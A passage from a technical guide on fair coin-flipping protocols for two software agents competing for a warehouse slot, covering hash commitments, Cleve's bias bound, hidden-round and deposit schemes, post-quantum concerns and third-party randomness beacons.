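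Reusing a nonce also exposes the committed bit. If A uses Monday's nonce again on Tuesday, B knows it from Monday's opening and can find the new bit by computing only two hashes, even though the session number has changed.

#### Running it again

Lalev's protocol was a response to a scandal over Bulgarian court software. Since 2007, Bulgarian courts had assigned cases to judges by computer, and most used a program called LawChoice. An investigation at the end of 2014 concluded that even unskilled users could manipulate it. A user could back up the data files, draw a judge, restore the files if they disliked the result, and draw again. Deleting the files removed every trace of the earlier draws. In a court with five judges, someone who wanted a particular judge would need five draws on average, and ten draws would be enough 89% of the time.

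A cannot do this alone with a shared coin, because each new run needs a fresh bit from B. But A can still claim that the connection failed and ask for another run. In Hyperledger's protocol, if an agent has set a time limit on the caller's choice and the recorder's opening does not arrive in time, the protocol must restart. A recorder that sees it has lost can therefore get another flip by staying silent.

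A and B can also rerun the flip together to deceive someone else, such as a warehouse that expects them to pick at random which truck it will inspect. They can discard transcripts until they get one they like, or make one up. Consecutive session numbers help only if someone outside the pair records each session as it starts. The warehouse could do this, and if the register then went from session 41 to session 44, it would know that two runs were missing. The warehouse could also add its own random number to the draw. Silva and colleagues similarly advise that the participants in court cases include opponents, such as the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

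### Judging a finished transcript

An outsider can check a flip from the messages and public keys, without looking inside either agent. The outsider should get the messages from each agent separately. Silva and colleagues warn that a server relaying messages could collude with one participant and show auditors a different commitment from the one the others received. Two different commitments signed with the same key for the same draw would prove that the signer cheated.

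The outsider should work through these checks:

1. Verify every signature against the keys in the session record.
2. Look up the session number in the register. It should be new, and any gap before it needs an explanation.
3. Confirm that both agents signed the record, including the meaning of every possible result, before A committed.
4. Compare the two agents' copies and look for conflicting messages with the same signature.
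5. Check that B's message repeats A's hash. This proves that B answered that particular commitment, and A cannot later replace it with another.
6. Recompute the hash from A's opening. The value must lie in the allowed range, and the nonce must have its full length and appear in no earlier session.
7. Combine the values, look up the outcome and compare it with what the agents actually did.

A program can do all of this, and Blum wanted his judge to be one, to save expense. His judge first collects all the signed messages and dismisses the case if n is more than five years old. If A produces a message in which B refers to an earlier signed message from A, B must hand over that earlier message or the judge finds B guilty of cheating. The judge also tests n and blames B if n fails. If A's opened numbers do not match the squares that A sent, the judge finds A guilty. Otherwise the judge works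 out the bits and gives both parties a dated statement of the result.

The judge also has to deal with flips that stopped halfway. If either party can produce a message from the flip that the other party signed, the judge makes them finish the flip. Otherwise, the judge declares the protocol terminated.

This leaves A exposed after its first message, because B could stop replying, keep A's signed squares, and go to court much later, claiming that it sent its guesses and that A quit because A had lost. Blum advised that if A does not want to wait, it should get a letter from the judge ending the protocol. For the slot, an expiry time in the session record would serve the same purpose.

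## Deciding how much computing power to guard against

A committed bit stays secret and fixed only if neither agent can break the commitment before the exchange ends. Two agents that exchange ordinary messages have to assume a limit on each other's computing power, even though assuming none would be safer. Every coin-flipping protocol between them gives one side a strategy that wins every time, and only a lack of computing power can keep that side from finding it.

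### Why no protocol survives unlimited computing

The conversations a protocol allows form a tree. At each branching point, one agent picks its next message from those an honest agent might send. If the protocol always ends with a winner whom both honest agents accept, each path ends with the slot going to A or to B.

We can mark each point in the tree with the agent that can force a win from there, working backwards from the ends. Each end is marked with its winner. At every earlier point, one agent chooses the next message. The point gets that agent's mark if at least one option leads to a point with the same mark, and the other agent's mark otherwise. If the start is marked A, then A can beat an honest B every time by always choosing a message that leads to another point marked A. If the start is marked B, then B can do the same to A. The honest agent's secret random choices don't help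 it, because the strategy works whatever it sends. It also can't tell that its partner is cheating, because every message it receives could have come from an honest partner.

*Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) gives the general rule that, for each result, either Alice can force it or Bob can force the opposite. This allows coins where both can force the same result. Suppose each agent says yes with probability 0.707, and the coin shows 1 only if both say yes, which happens half the time. Either agent can force a 0 by saying no, but neither can guarantee a 1. That would be tolerable if nobody wanted a 0, but in the slot example, each result favors someone.

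The agents gain a little room if they accept that some honest flips will fail and leave no winner. Let q be the share of honest flips that fail, and let p_A and p_B be the best chances of winning that a cheating A and a cheating B can get. Then

(1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) ≤ q.

The inequality holds at every end of the tree, since the left side is 0 if someone has won, and both sides are 1 if the flip has failed. It also holds at each earlier step. When A moves, a cheating A takes the best option, while an honest A picks at random, so the left side cannot exceed the average of its values over A's options. If each cheat is to have at most a 60% chance of winning, at least 16% of flips between honest players must fail. If no flips fail, one of the two chances must be 100%, which is the earlier result. Rerunning failed flips until someone wins therefore lets one player cheat and be sure of winning again.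 *Tight Bounds for Classical and Quantum Coin Flipping* (Hänggi and Wullschleger, 2010) works out exactly which flips are possible when honest players may fail in this way.

A larger group can do better than A and B alone. *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (Amini Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee, 2019) studies n processors that each broadcast a message in turn. A cheat with unlimited computing power may restart one of them after seeing its message. If every processor sends a random bit and the majority decides, the cheat can shift the probability of either result by at most 1/√(2πn). Keeping the shift below one percentage point takes 1,592 processors, or 625 with the paper's improved protocol. With only A and B, a cheat controls half of the participants and can choose all of its messages freely.

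### Giving the weaker agent the stronger protection

In the hash-based flip, the moves that matter are A's hash, B's bit and A's opening. If some hash can be opened both as 0 and as 1, an unlimited A can find it, send it, wait for B's bit and then choose the opening that wins. If every hash can be opened only one way, an unlimited B can work out A's bit and choose its own bit to win. So no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding.

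Real agents have to find the winning strategy before they can use it. A and B should therefore pick a commitment whose winning strategy belongs to the agent less able to find it. The other property then protects the weaker agent against any amount of computing power.

With a hash, the length of the nonce can determine which agent is protected against unlimited computing power. SHA-512, a hash function in the same family as SHA-256, has 2^512 possible outputs. If A uses a 192-bit nonce, there are 2^192 ways to commit to 0 and 2^192 ways to commit to 1, so there are 2^384 pairs containing one of each. Each pair produces the same hash with probability 1/2^512, so the chance that any hash has openings for both bits is about 1/2^128. With a 1,024-bit nonce, a typical hash has about 2^512 openings for each bit, so even an unlimited B could hardly tell which bit A meant. These estimates assume that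 SHA-512 behaves like a random function, which nobody has proved.

| | 192-bit nonce | 1,024-bit nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Protected without any limit on computing | The receiver, because the sender has no second opening to find | The sender, because the hash fits both bits about equally well |
| Limit that the other agent relies on | The receiver cannot search 2^192 nonces | The sender cannot compute the roughly 2^256 hashes needed to find a matching pair |
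| When to choose it | The sender is stronger | The receiver is stronger, or the value must stay secret for years |

Suppose A's developer owns several large data centers and B runs on one rented server. If A commits, the short nonce protects B. If B commits, it should use the long nonce. In both cases, the coin flip depends on an assumption about B's computing power, and A is well placed to judge that it has more resources than B.

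An agent's computing power includes whatever its client or developer could supply, so even a small model can rent a cluster for an hour. If neither side can tell which is stronger, they can decide by how long binding and secrecy each have to last. Binding matters only until the commitment is opened, but the receiver can keep a copy and try to break its secrecy for years. If A commits to the most its client would pay and may never open the commitment, it should use the long nonce.

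### What one-way functions have to do with it

The agents also need to know what kind of limit on computing power is enough. *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) proves that a protocol can keep the bias at or below a fixed value under 1/2, even 0.499, only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. With a bias of 0.499, a cheat could win the slot 999 times in 1,000, leaving the honest side a chance worth 30 cents. Roughly, if there were no one-way functions, an agent could look at the messages so far, reconstruct private choices that would explain them, play out possible endings and steer towards those it wins. An earlier result by Haitner and Omri covered only protocols with a bias of up to about 0.207.

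Conversely, cryptographers can build commitments and pseudorandom generators from any one-way function. That gives a working coin, except that a party can still bias the result by quitting. Cleve proved in 1986 that this bias is unavoidable in general.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether finding solutions to certain problems is much harder than checking them. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that even if finding solutions turned out not to be much harder, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently the problems could be solved.

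For A and B, the function only has to be one-way for the weaker agent. If A could reverse everything and B could not, a commitment from A with the short nonce would still give both a fair coin. But A could also forge B's signatures, so the transcript would prove nothing to an outsider, and the warehouse would have to record the messages as the agents sent them.

### Random to whom?

A and B can safely draw their bits from a pseudorandom generator, even though its output is fixed and computable. The output is random only relative to an observer with limited computing power.

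The digits of π, for example, are not random in an absolute sense, because a short program can produce as many of them as needed. Suppose A picks a secret starting place among the first trillion digits and writes 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even one. The bits look like coin flips to someone with pencil and paper, but an opponent with the digits on disk can search for a starting place that matches the bits so far. After about 60 bits there will almost certainly be only one, and the opponent can predict every later bit.

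A good generator works like A's scheme but has far too many starting places to search. The usual definition makes "too many" precise by limiting the attacker's running time. Håstad and Näslund (2003) study whether an attacker can predict single bits of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption method. They consider only attackers that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Since an attacker can always guess a bit, they count one as successful if it does slightly better than guessing.

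That definition concerns how computing time grows, but A and B have a deadline. B needs to know whether A could predict B's next bit within ten seconds on the best machines A can get. Output that looks random to B may not fool A, so B should choose its seed length based on A's resources. Slow computation can also be useful, because delay functions produce a coin flip from a calculation that nobody can finish before the agents have committed.

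### Ten seconds and five years

Blum expected products of two 80-digit primes to resist factoring for five years from 1980. The first publicly known factorisation of such a number came about 18 years after that period ended, in April 2003, when a German team factored RSA-160, a number from a public challenge. Factoring one number of a given size also doesn't make the next one easy. AI Impacts notes that 116-digit numbers had been factored by 1991, but factoring a particular one was still an achievement in 1996.

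A longer forecast from the same period failed badly. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, estimated that factoring a 125-digit product of two primes would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method then known. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that the magazine published a slightly larger product as a challenge that year. A worldwide group of volunteers factored it in 1994. Rivest's estimate assumed that the method would stay the same, but both methods and machines improved over those 17 years. Blum asked for only five years, which left much less time for a better method to appear.

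The deadline also changes how much hardware an attacker needs. The 232-digit factorisation took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single processor core. An attacker with five years to do it would need 400 cores, which a small company can afford, while one with ten seconds would need about six billion, even if the work could be divided perfectly.

The ten seconds limit the attacker only if it cannot start early. In Blum's protocol, B publishes n once and may use it for years, so A can work on factoring it the whole time. With the hash, A could start looking for a double opening as soon as it knows the session record. B should therefore add a fresh random string to the record just before the flip, and both agents should reject late messages.

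Other parts of the same exchange must stay secure for longer. If B brings a dispute three years later, A's signatures must still be hard to forge. Old commitments are at risk too, which is partly why Blum limited lawsuits to five years. He noted that the limit is unnecessary if Alice signs her opening, since the signature fixes which numbers she revealed.

Encrypted messages have to stay secure the longest. If B's client sends B its highest price over the internet, an eavesdropper can store the traffic and try to decrypt it later with a better computer. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later".

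### Quantum computers and AI codebreakers

Among better computers, people worry most about quantum ones. A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and would break Blum's protocol, RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that most software uses today. According to Cloudflare, as of October 2025 no quantum computer could break any key in real use, and the largest number factored without cheating was 15. That record is a poor warning sign, though, because even conservative estimates have quantum computers breaking today's keys less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring.

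Hash commitments resist quantum attacks much better. A quantum search reduces 2^128 guesses to about 2^64 steps, but these have to run one after another, which would take almost 600 years at a billion steps per second. A and B can therefore keep their hash and replace only the encryption and signatures around it. Cloudflare's *A look at the latest post-quantum signature standardization candidates* (2024) puts encryption first because traffic stored now could be decrypted later, while new signatures only have to be ready by the time a quantum computer arrives. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

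The replacements are new, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in schemes of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the attack became public.

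HAWK was not in use, and older designs have held up better. The same model sped up the best attack on a version of the AES cipher weakened from ten rounds to seven by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, which makes it impractical. The model improved attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function, by less than a factor of ten.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main new US standards for key exchange and signatures. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions. An independent group of cryptographers found no practical threat. It estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, but expects others to refine the attack soon, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). Anthropic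 called the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices like these may have undiscovered weaknesses, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

Neither finding breaks a coin flip today, but both affect how A and B should set their limit. A's developer may find the next weakness and know about it well before B does. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public in late July. Checking can add to the delay. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it worked. B's safety margin therefore has to cover unpublished methods as well as faster machines.

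Suppose an opponent can compute 10^21 hashes per second, about as many as all Bitcoin mining machines together. In ten seconds, it has about one chance in 3 × 10^16 of guessing a 128-bit nonce. If a new method halved the nonce's effective length, as the attack on HAWK roughly did to its keys, the opponent could search the remaining 2^64 possibilities in about a fiftieth of a second. With a 192-bit nonce, 2^96 possibilities would remain, and the opponent would have about one chance in eight million of guessing the nonce in ten seconds. The longer nonce adds eight bytes to each flip.

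The review group also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The agents could sign every message with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. SLH-DSA is a hash-based scheme that the lattice attack does not affect, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes.

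Combining commitments is less straightforward, because each way of doing it protects one agent more and the other less. If A commits to the same bit with two different hash functions, it cannot change the bit unless both functions fail, but B can read the bit if either function leaks it. If A splits its bit into two random bits whose exclusive or is the real bit, and commits to each with a different function, B must break both functions to read the real bit, but A needs to break only one to change it. The agents should again choose the version that gives the weaker side more protection.

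### Coins that rely on physics

Agents with special equipment don't have to assume any limit on each other's computing power. In quantum coin flipping, they exchange particles of light whose state a receiver generally cannot read without disturbing it. How fair the flip can be depends on whether each side's preferred result is known. If it is, they need only a *weak* coin flip, which stops each side from forcing the result it wants. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* reports that the bias can then be made as small as they like with enough messages.

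A *strong* coin flip has to stop each side from forcing either result, and its bias cannot be brought below about 0.207. Alexei Kitaev proved that the two sides' best chances of forcing the same result always multiply to at least 1/2, so at least one of those chances is 0.707 or more. The slot needs only a weak flip, since each agent is known to want it. Researchers in Paris have run a quantum coin flip over 15 kilometres, accepting that a small share of honest flips would fail. But two agents in ordinary data centers have no quantum link.

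Relativistic protocols use ordinary messages and rely on no signal travelling faster than light. Suppose each agent has a server in New York and another in Los Angeles, about 3,900 kilometres apart. Light takes 13 milliseconds to cover that distance. At an agreed instant, A gives its bit to B's server in New York, and B gives its bit to A's server in Los Angeles. If both bits arrive within 13 milliseconds of that instant, neither agent can have seen the other's bit before choosing its own. The tree argument doesn't apply, because neither agent moves second. B still has to trust its own clocks, know where its servers are and keep its bit secret until the agreed instant, which is hard to guarantee on machines rented from someone else.

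## Setting the rule for a party that quits

In the hash-based flip, A sees the result first and can decline to open its hash if it has lost. B cannot open the hash itself, and the warehouse still needs a name by eight.

If the agents have agreed that B flips its own coin when A quits, A wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as if B had agreed to one rerun. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017) give the same bias of 1/4 for a party that waits for the result and then quits, in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*. This bias costs B's client $75 a morning. Allowing more reruns increases the bias, and with up to three, A wins 15 times in 16.

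B could also accept that there is no result. Cryptographers call a protocol *secure with abort* if the worst a cheater can do is deny the other side its result. But if the warehouse gets no name, neither truck gets the slot, so A can offer to sell B the opening. B's client would pay up to $300 for it, and sending it costs A nothing.

Only A can gain by going silent, because B sends its bit before it knows anything about A's.

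### Letting the quitter lose

The simplest rule is that whoever misses a deadline loses the slot. A then gains nothing by hiding a loss, and wins at most half the time. Chung, Guo and colleagues (*Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, 2018) call this *weak fairness* and trace it to Blum. A cheating party can bias the result only against itself, as in a weak quantum flip.

The agents also have to agree on who quit. Chung and colleagues assume a broadcast channel on which everyone can see whose message is missing, but two agents on a private line have nothing like it. Without one, B can exploit the rule. If B receives an opening that shows A has won, it can claim the opening never came and take the slot by default. A can produce the opening later, but B will say that A sent it too late. Both agents should therefore post their messages to a mailbox at the warehouse, which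 only has to stamp each one with its arrival time.

The deadline for opening can be late, because the result is fixed once A's hash and B's bit are in the mailbox. If both arrive by seven, A can have until 7:55 to open, and can resend by another route if the first one fails. Suppose 2% of A's openings get lost. A would have won half of those flips, so the rule costs A's client 1% of $300, or $3 a morning on average. A second, independent route with the same failure rate cuts this to six cents.

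Accidents are easier to deal with than sabotage. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev require a stronger kind of fairness than Blum does, partly because an attacker might control the connection and block messages. If B could flood A's server with traffic until 7:55, B would get the slot every morning by default.

### When nobody knows who wants what

Losing the slot deters A from quitting only because A wants the slot. Suppose the agents instead flip a coin to decide who makes the first offer in a price negotiation. Going first helps some negotiators and hurts others, depending on limits they keep secret. If a quitter has to go second, an A that wants to go second can guarantee it by quitting. Every fixed penalty has this flaw. If B flips a fresh coin when A quits, A's chance of getting the result it prefers is at most 3/4, but A can bias the flip toward either result.

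The same problem affects random strings that the agents will use later, for example to choose which of twenty shared delivery routes to drop. A can work out the chosen route as soon as it sees the string, and nobody could have listed beforehand which strings count as losing.

*Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) adds an authority that certifies each party's preference and publishes only totals. An honest party then gets either a fair coin or, if someone deviates, a coin that leaves the cheating side worse off than a fair one would. This would help with the first offer if the agents know what they want before the flip and can agree on an authority, but it does not help with the routes if the agents' preferences change before they use the string.

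In larger groups, agents who want different results can also collude. Chung and colleagues proved that if at least two agents want each result, every protocol lets some coalition raise its total expected winnings, even if cheaters can only quit. The proof allows coalitions of up to all but one of the agents. If a single agent wants 0 and all the others want 1, a protocol can prevent this. Everyone commits, the lone agent opens first, and the result is 0 if any of the others then fails to open.

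A divided group could also send one agent from each side to flip Blum's coin for everyone. This prevents any deviation that benefits every member of a coalition, but an agent could still deliberately lose the flip to help allies on the other side. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let each player assign its own value to every outcome and still find protocols that resist some coalitions of more than half the players.

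The mailbox matters even more in a group. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* that without a broadcast channel, no protocol gives this kind of fairness if a third or more of the group may collude, except in one special case with six parties.

### A limit on every two-party protocol

If losing would not deter A from quitting, B needs a coin whose chance of heads stays close to 1/2 even if A quits at the worst moment. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that some bias always remains.

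His theorem covers protocols with r rounds, in each of which A sends a message and then B does. An honest agent whose partner quits must still output a bit. Suppose that two honest agents output the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one of the agents has an efficient strategy that gives the other's output a bias of at least

ε / (4r + 1).

If honest agents always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). With 10 rounds that is 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points, which would cost $3.66 a morning in the slot example. With 1,000 rounds it is 1/8,002, or about four cents a morning. Stronger cryptography cannot lower the bound, because the cheater just runs the honest program and stops early.

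The proof uses the outputs each agent would give if its partner stopped at various points. Let b₀ be B's output if A never sends anything, and bᵢ B's output if A stops after its message in round i. Let a₁ be A's output if B never sends anything, and aᵢ₊₁ A's output if B stops after round i. The outputs of a completed run are aᵣ₊₁ and bᵣ.

Before any message, a₁ and b₀ are independent, so if b₀ is fair, they agree exactly half the time. The final outputs agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Updating one bit at a time, from b₀ to b₁, then a₁ to a₂, then b₁ to b₂ and so on, turns the first pair into the last in 2r steps. The probability of agreement must therefore rise by at least ε over those steps.

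A cheat can exploit each rise. Take the step from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ. A can compute aᵢ before it sends its message in round i. To push B towards 0, A sends the message if aᵢ is 0 and then quits, which leaves B with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A quits at once and leaves B with bᵢ₋₁. To push B towards 1, A does the reverse. The biases from these two strategies add up to

P(aᵢ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁),

which is exactly the rise in agreement at that step. B has a matching pair of strategies for each step from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁. That makes 4r strategies, and Cleve adds one more, in which A quits at the very start, to cover the case where b₀ is not fair. When all 4r + 1 biases are added together, the terms in the middle cancel and leave at least ε. At least one strategy must then reach the average, ε/(4r + 1).

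Cleve extended the result to groups in which half the members may cheat by letting A act for one half and B for the other.

The hash-based flip takes two rounds, and B sends no message in the second. The bound for two rounds is only 1/18, but A can get 1/4 by quitting, so a better protocol might let a quitter do much less harm.

### Many small flips

Cleve's paper also describes a protocol that spreads the decision over many flips. A commits to r bits at the start. In each round, B sends a bit and A opens one commitment. Whoever wins the most flips gets the slot. If A stops opening commitments, B replaces A's remaining bits with random ones.

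A can escape only one lost flip by quitting, and one flip rarely decides a long contest. With 101 flips, a single flip decides the result only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. A can do no better than quit at the first flip it loses. B's replacement bit turns that loss into a win half the time, so A wins about 54% of mornings instead of 75%.

*Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the lead after r flips is usually no more than about √r, so the chance that a single flip changes the result is of order 1/√r. The bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

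The protocol needs only commitments, which can be built from one-way functions. In *Black-box use of One-way Functions is Useless for Optimal Fair Coin-Tossing*, Maji and Wang proved that a bias of order 1/√r is the smallest possible for protocols that use a one-way function as a black box, without relying on how it works inside. In *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*, Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021) found that any protocol with a fixed number of rounds and a bias much smaller than 1/√r, however it is constructed, would also give at least a weak form of key agreement, in which two strangers settle on a secret while others listen. Nobody knows how to get key agreement from one-way functions alone.

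### Hiding the round that counts

Moran and colleagues brought the bias down to order 1/r by keeping both agents from knowing when the real coin appears. The agents begin with a *secure computation*, a protocol by which parties compute a joint result from secret inputs without showing them to each other. Here it does the work of an honest dealer:

1. The dealer picks a secret round between 1 and r at random, and flips a fair coin.
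2. It prepares one bit for A and one for B in every round. Before the secret round, these are independent random bits. From the secret round on, all of them equal the coin.
3. It splits each bit into two shares whose exclusive or is the bit, and gives one share to each agent. A single share looks random and reveals nothing.
4. In each round, B sends the share that A needs to read its bit, and then A sends the share that B needs. Tags on the shares let each agent detect a false one.
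5. An agent whose partner quits outputs the last bit it has read. If it has read none, it flips its own coin.

If A quits before the secret round, neither agent has seen the coin, and B outputs a random bit. If A quits after that round, B already has the coin. A can gain only by quitting in the secret round, when A has read the coin and B still has an unrelated bit. A cannot recognise that round and quits in it with probability at most 1/r. Even then, B's bit differs from the coin only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). A can get almost that much by quitting the first time it reads a bit it doesn't want, which gives a bias of (1 − 2⁻ʳ)/(2r).

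A refined version also hides which agent reads the coin first and roughly halves the bias, to about 1/(4r). Cleve's bound is about half that, and Moran and colleagues left the gap open.

The table shows the average cost to B's client per morning if A quits as profitably as it can. The second column uses the simpler version of the hidden-round protocol.

| Rounds | Majority of flips | Hidden round | Least possible under Cleve's theorem |
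|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $34 | $14 | $3.33 |
| 101 | $12 | $1.49 | $0.37 |
| 1,001 | $3.78 | $0.15 | $0.04 |

At 50 milliseconds a round, 101 rounds take about five seconds, plus the time for the dealing. The dealing needs *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them, without the sender finding out which one or the receiver learning anything about the other. Assuming that oblivious transfer is possible is a stronger assumption than assuming that one-way functions exist, and it is still unknown whether a bias of order 1/r requires it. Moran and colleagues also warned that general methods for secure computation often add a large overhead, and they left a practical version of the dealing as an open problem.

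#### Partial fairness

Moran and colleagues define security by comparing their protocol with an ideal flip, in which a trusted party always delivers the result to both sides. A protocol is *1/p-secure* if no efficient test can distinguish it from the ideal with an advantage of more than 1/p, plus a negligible amount. For a coin, this means a bias of at most 1/p, which is 1/202 with 101 rounds.

Cryptographers call this partial fairness, and it also applies to calculations on the parties' secret inputs. Moran and colleagues report that Gordon and Katz extended the method to any efficiently computable function where at least one party has a limited number of possible inputs. The error grows with that number, and is of order 10/r if one agent has ten possible inputs. Gordon and Katz also found a function with very many inputs and outputs for which no protocol can be 1/p-secure for any p above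 2, assuming that very strong one-way functions exist.

All failures count equally under the definition, so a protocol could meet it and still expose B's secret input in one run out of p. This doesn't matter for a coin toss, which has no inputs, but agents with secrets should also ask for security with abort.

### Changing the conditions

Cleve's bound doesn't apply if most of the participants are honest. Buchbinder and colleagues note that a completely fair coin is then possible, given a broadcast channel. Each participant splits its bit into shares so that any majority of the group can rebuild it and no minority can read it. If a participant quits, the others can still recover its bit. Two agents have no honest majority if one of them cheats, but they can get one by adding a single outside service that doesn't collude with either agent. If two of three participants may cheat, some bias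 is again unavoidable, and the protocol from Buchbinder and colleagues reduces it to order √(log r)/r.

Cleve's argument also assumes that a cheat can work out its own output before deciding whether to send the next message. A *delay function* prevents this, because computing it requires a long series of steps that extra machines cannot shorten. Suppose A sends a random string and B has ten seconds to send another. The coin is the last bit of a delay function of both strings, and the function takes a minute to compute. If an agent sends nothing, the other uses a string of zeros in place of the missing one. Neither agent can learn the result while it still has a message to withhold. The coin is safe as long as the cheat's machine is less than six times as fast as the honest agent's, but both agents have to spend a minute computing it.

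*Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proves that delay functions are enough for a fair coin toss even if all participants but one cheat. Earlier work had shown that delay functions are also necessary for such a toss.

### Making quitting expensive

The agents can also keep the ordinary hash-based flip and charge for quitting. Before the flip, A puts down a deposit D, which it gets back if it opens its commitment on time. If it doesn't, A forfeits the deposit and B flips a fresh coin.

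Suppose A has lost. If it opens, it gets its deposit back and no slot. If it goes silent, it has an even chance of a slot worth V and loses D. Quitting is unprofitable when

D > V/2.

With V at $300, the deposit has to exceed $150. If the replacement gave A the slot with some other probability q, the deposit would have to exceed qV.

The same $150 deposit is enough if the agents rerun the whole flip instead, provided A has to put down a new one each time. If one deposit covered the whole morning, A could forfeit it once and then quit for free until it won. A rerun would then be worth almost $300 to A, so the deposit would have to be at least that large.

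V is the slot's value to A's client, which B may not know. If A's truck is carrying fish that will spoil by three o'clock, the slot might be worth $2,000, and a $160 deposit would not stop A from quitting. The agents should base the deposit on the highest plausible V, though this ties up more money on ordinary mornings.

A protocol with a small bias doesn't allow a much smaller deposit. Suppose the agents use the hidden-round protocol, and A reads a winning bit in the second-to-last round and a losing bit in the last. A now knows the last round was the secret one and that B still has an unrelated bit. Quitting at that moment is worth $150, just as in the simple flip. This sequence of bits comes up only about once in 400 runs of 101 rounds, but a deposit meant to make quitting unprofitable in every case has to cover it.

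If B receives the forfeited deposit, it is fully compensated when A hides a loss. B loses the $300 slot it had won, but gets a fresh coin flip worth $150 on average and at least $150 in cash. But B could then profit by cutting A's connection, because it would get $300 or more in value if A went silent, compared with an average of $150 from an honest flip. The agents can remove this incentive by sending forfeited deposits to a charity instead, but then B is not compensated.

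A program can decide whether A has forfeited by comparing the opening with the hash and checking the time. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, by Bentov and Kumaresan, uses the Bitcoin network to impose a pre-agreed penalty on a party that quits after receiving its output. The agents could instead use another holder that they both trust with the money.

### Spotting a strategic quitter

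B can learn little from a single dropped connection. Over many mornings, though, B can tell honest failures from strategic ones, because an honest agent's connection fails as often when it has won as when it has lost.

To tell the difference, B has to know how the dropped flips would have ended, and A's commitments make that possible. The session record should require A to open its commitment for each dropped flip before the next flip starts, even though the slot is gone. A cannot change the committed bit, and B should count a refusal to open it as a loss. If A has dropped 12 flips and would have lost all of them, B can be fairly sure that A quit to avoid losing, since this would happen to an honest agent only once in 4,096 times.

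A more careful cheat might also drop some flips that it has won. Suppose 80% of A's dropped flips are losses, and B raises the alarm if A lost at least 12 of the first 16 flips it dropped. An honest agent would set off the alarm about 4% of the time, and this cheat about 80% of the time. By comparison, B needed hundreds of mornings to catch a cheat from the results of ordinary flips when A won 55% of those flips.

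If B replaces each dropped flip with a fresh coin, every loss A drops gains its client $150 on average, and every win it drops costs the client $150. A could escape detection completely by dropping wins and losses equally often, but these gains and costs would then cancel out, leaving A with no profit.

The point at which a flip breaks off also helps distinguish cheating from real failures. If A is cheating, it always stops after receiving B's bit, whereas a real failure can interrupt A's hash, B's bit or A's opening. Another clue is whether the failures cluster on mornings when the slot is unusually valuable.

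Under the rule that a quitter loses, B should not expect A to quit strategically. If most of A's missing openings would have been wins for A, someone between A and the mailbox is probably reading the openings and blocking the ones that favor A.

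## Choosing a third party to supply or vouch for the coin

A cheating agent gains by quitting only if it can still withhold something when it learns the result. If the random value comes from an outside source, and both agents have already signed an agreement on what it will decide, neither has anything left to withhold. If A loses and stops responding, B and the warehouse can still read the value and work out the same winner.

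A *randomness beacon* is a service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times. The agents need a beacon that publishes on time and whose next value nobody can know or control beforehand. They send it no data, so it has none of their secrets to keep. Because everyone can read its values, an agent must never use one as a secret nonce. Other third parties, such as a processor that runs a program for both agents, may also have to keep the agents' data secret.

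### One operator: the NIST beacon

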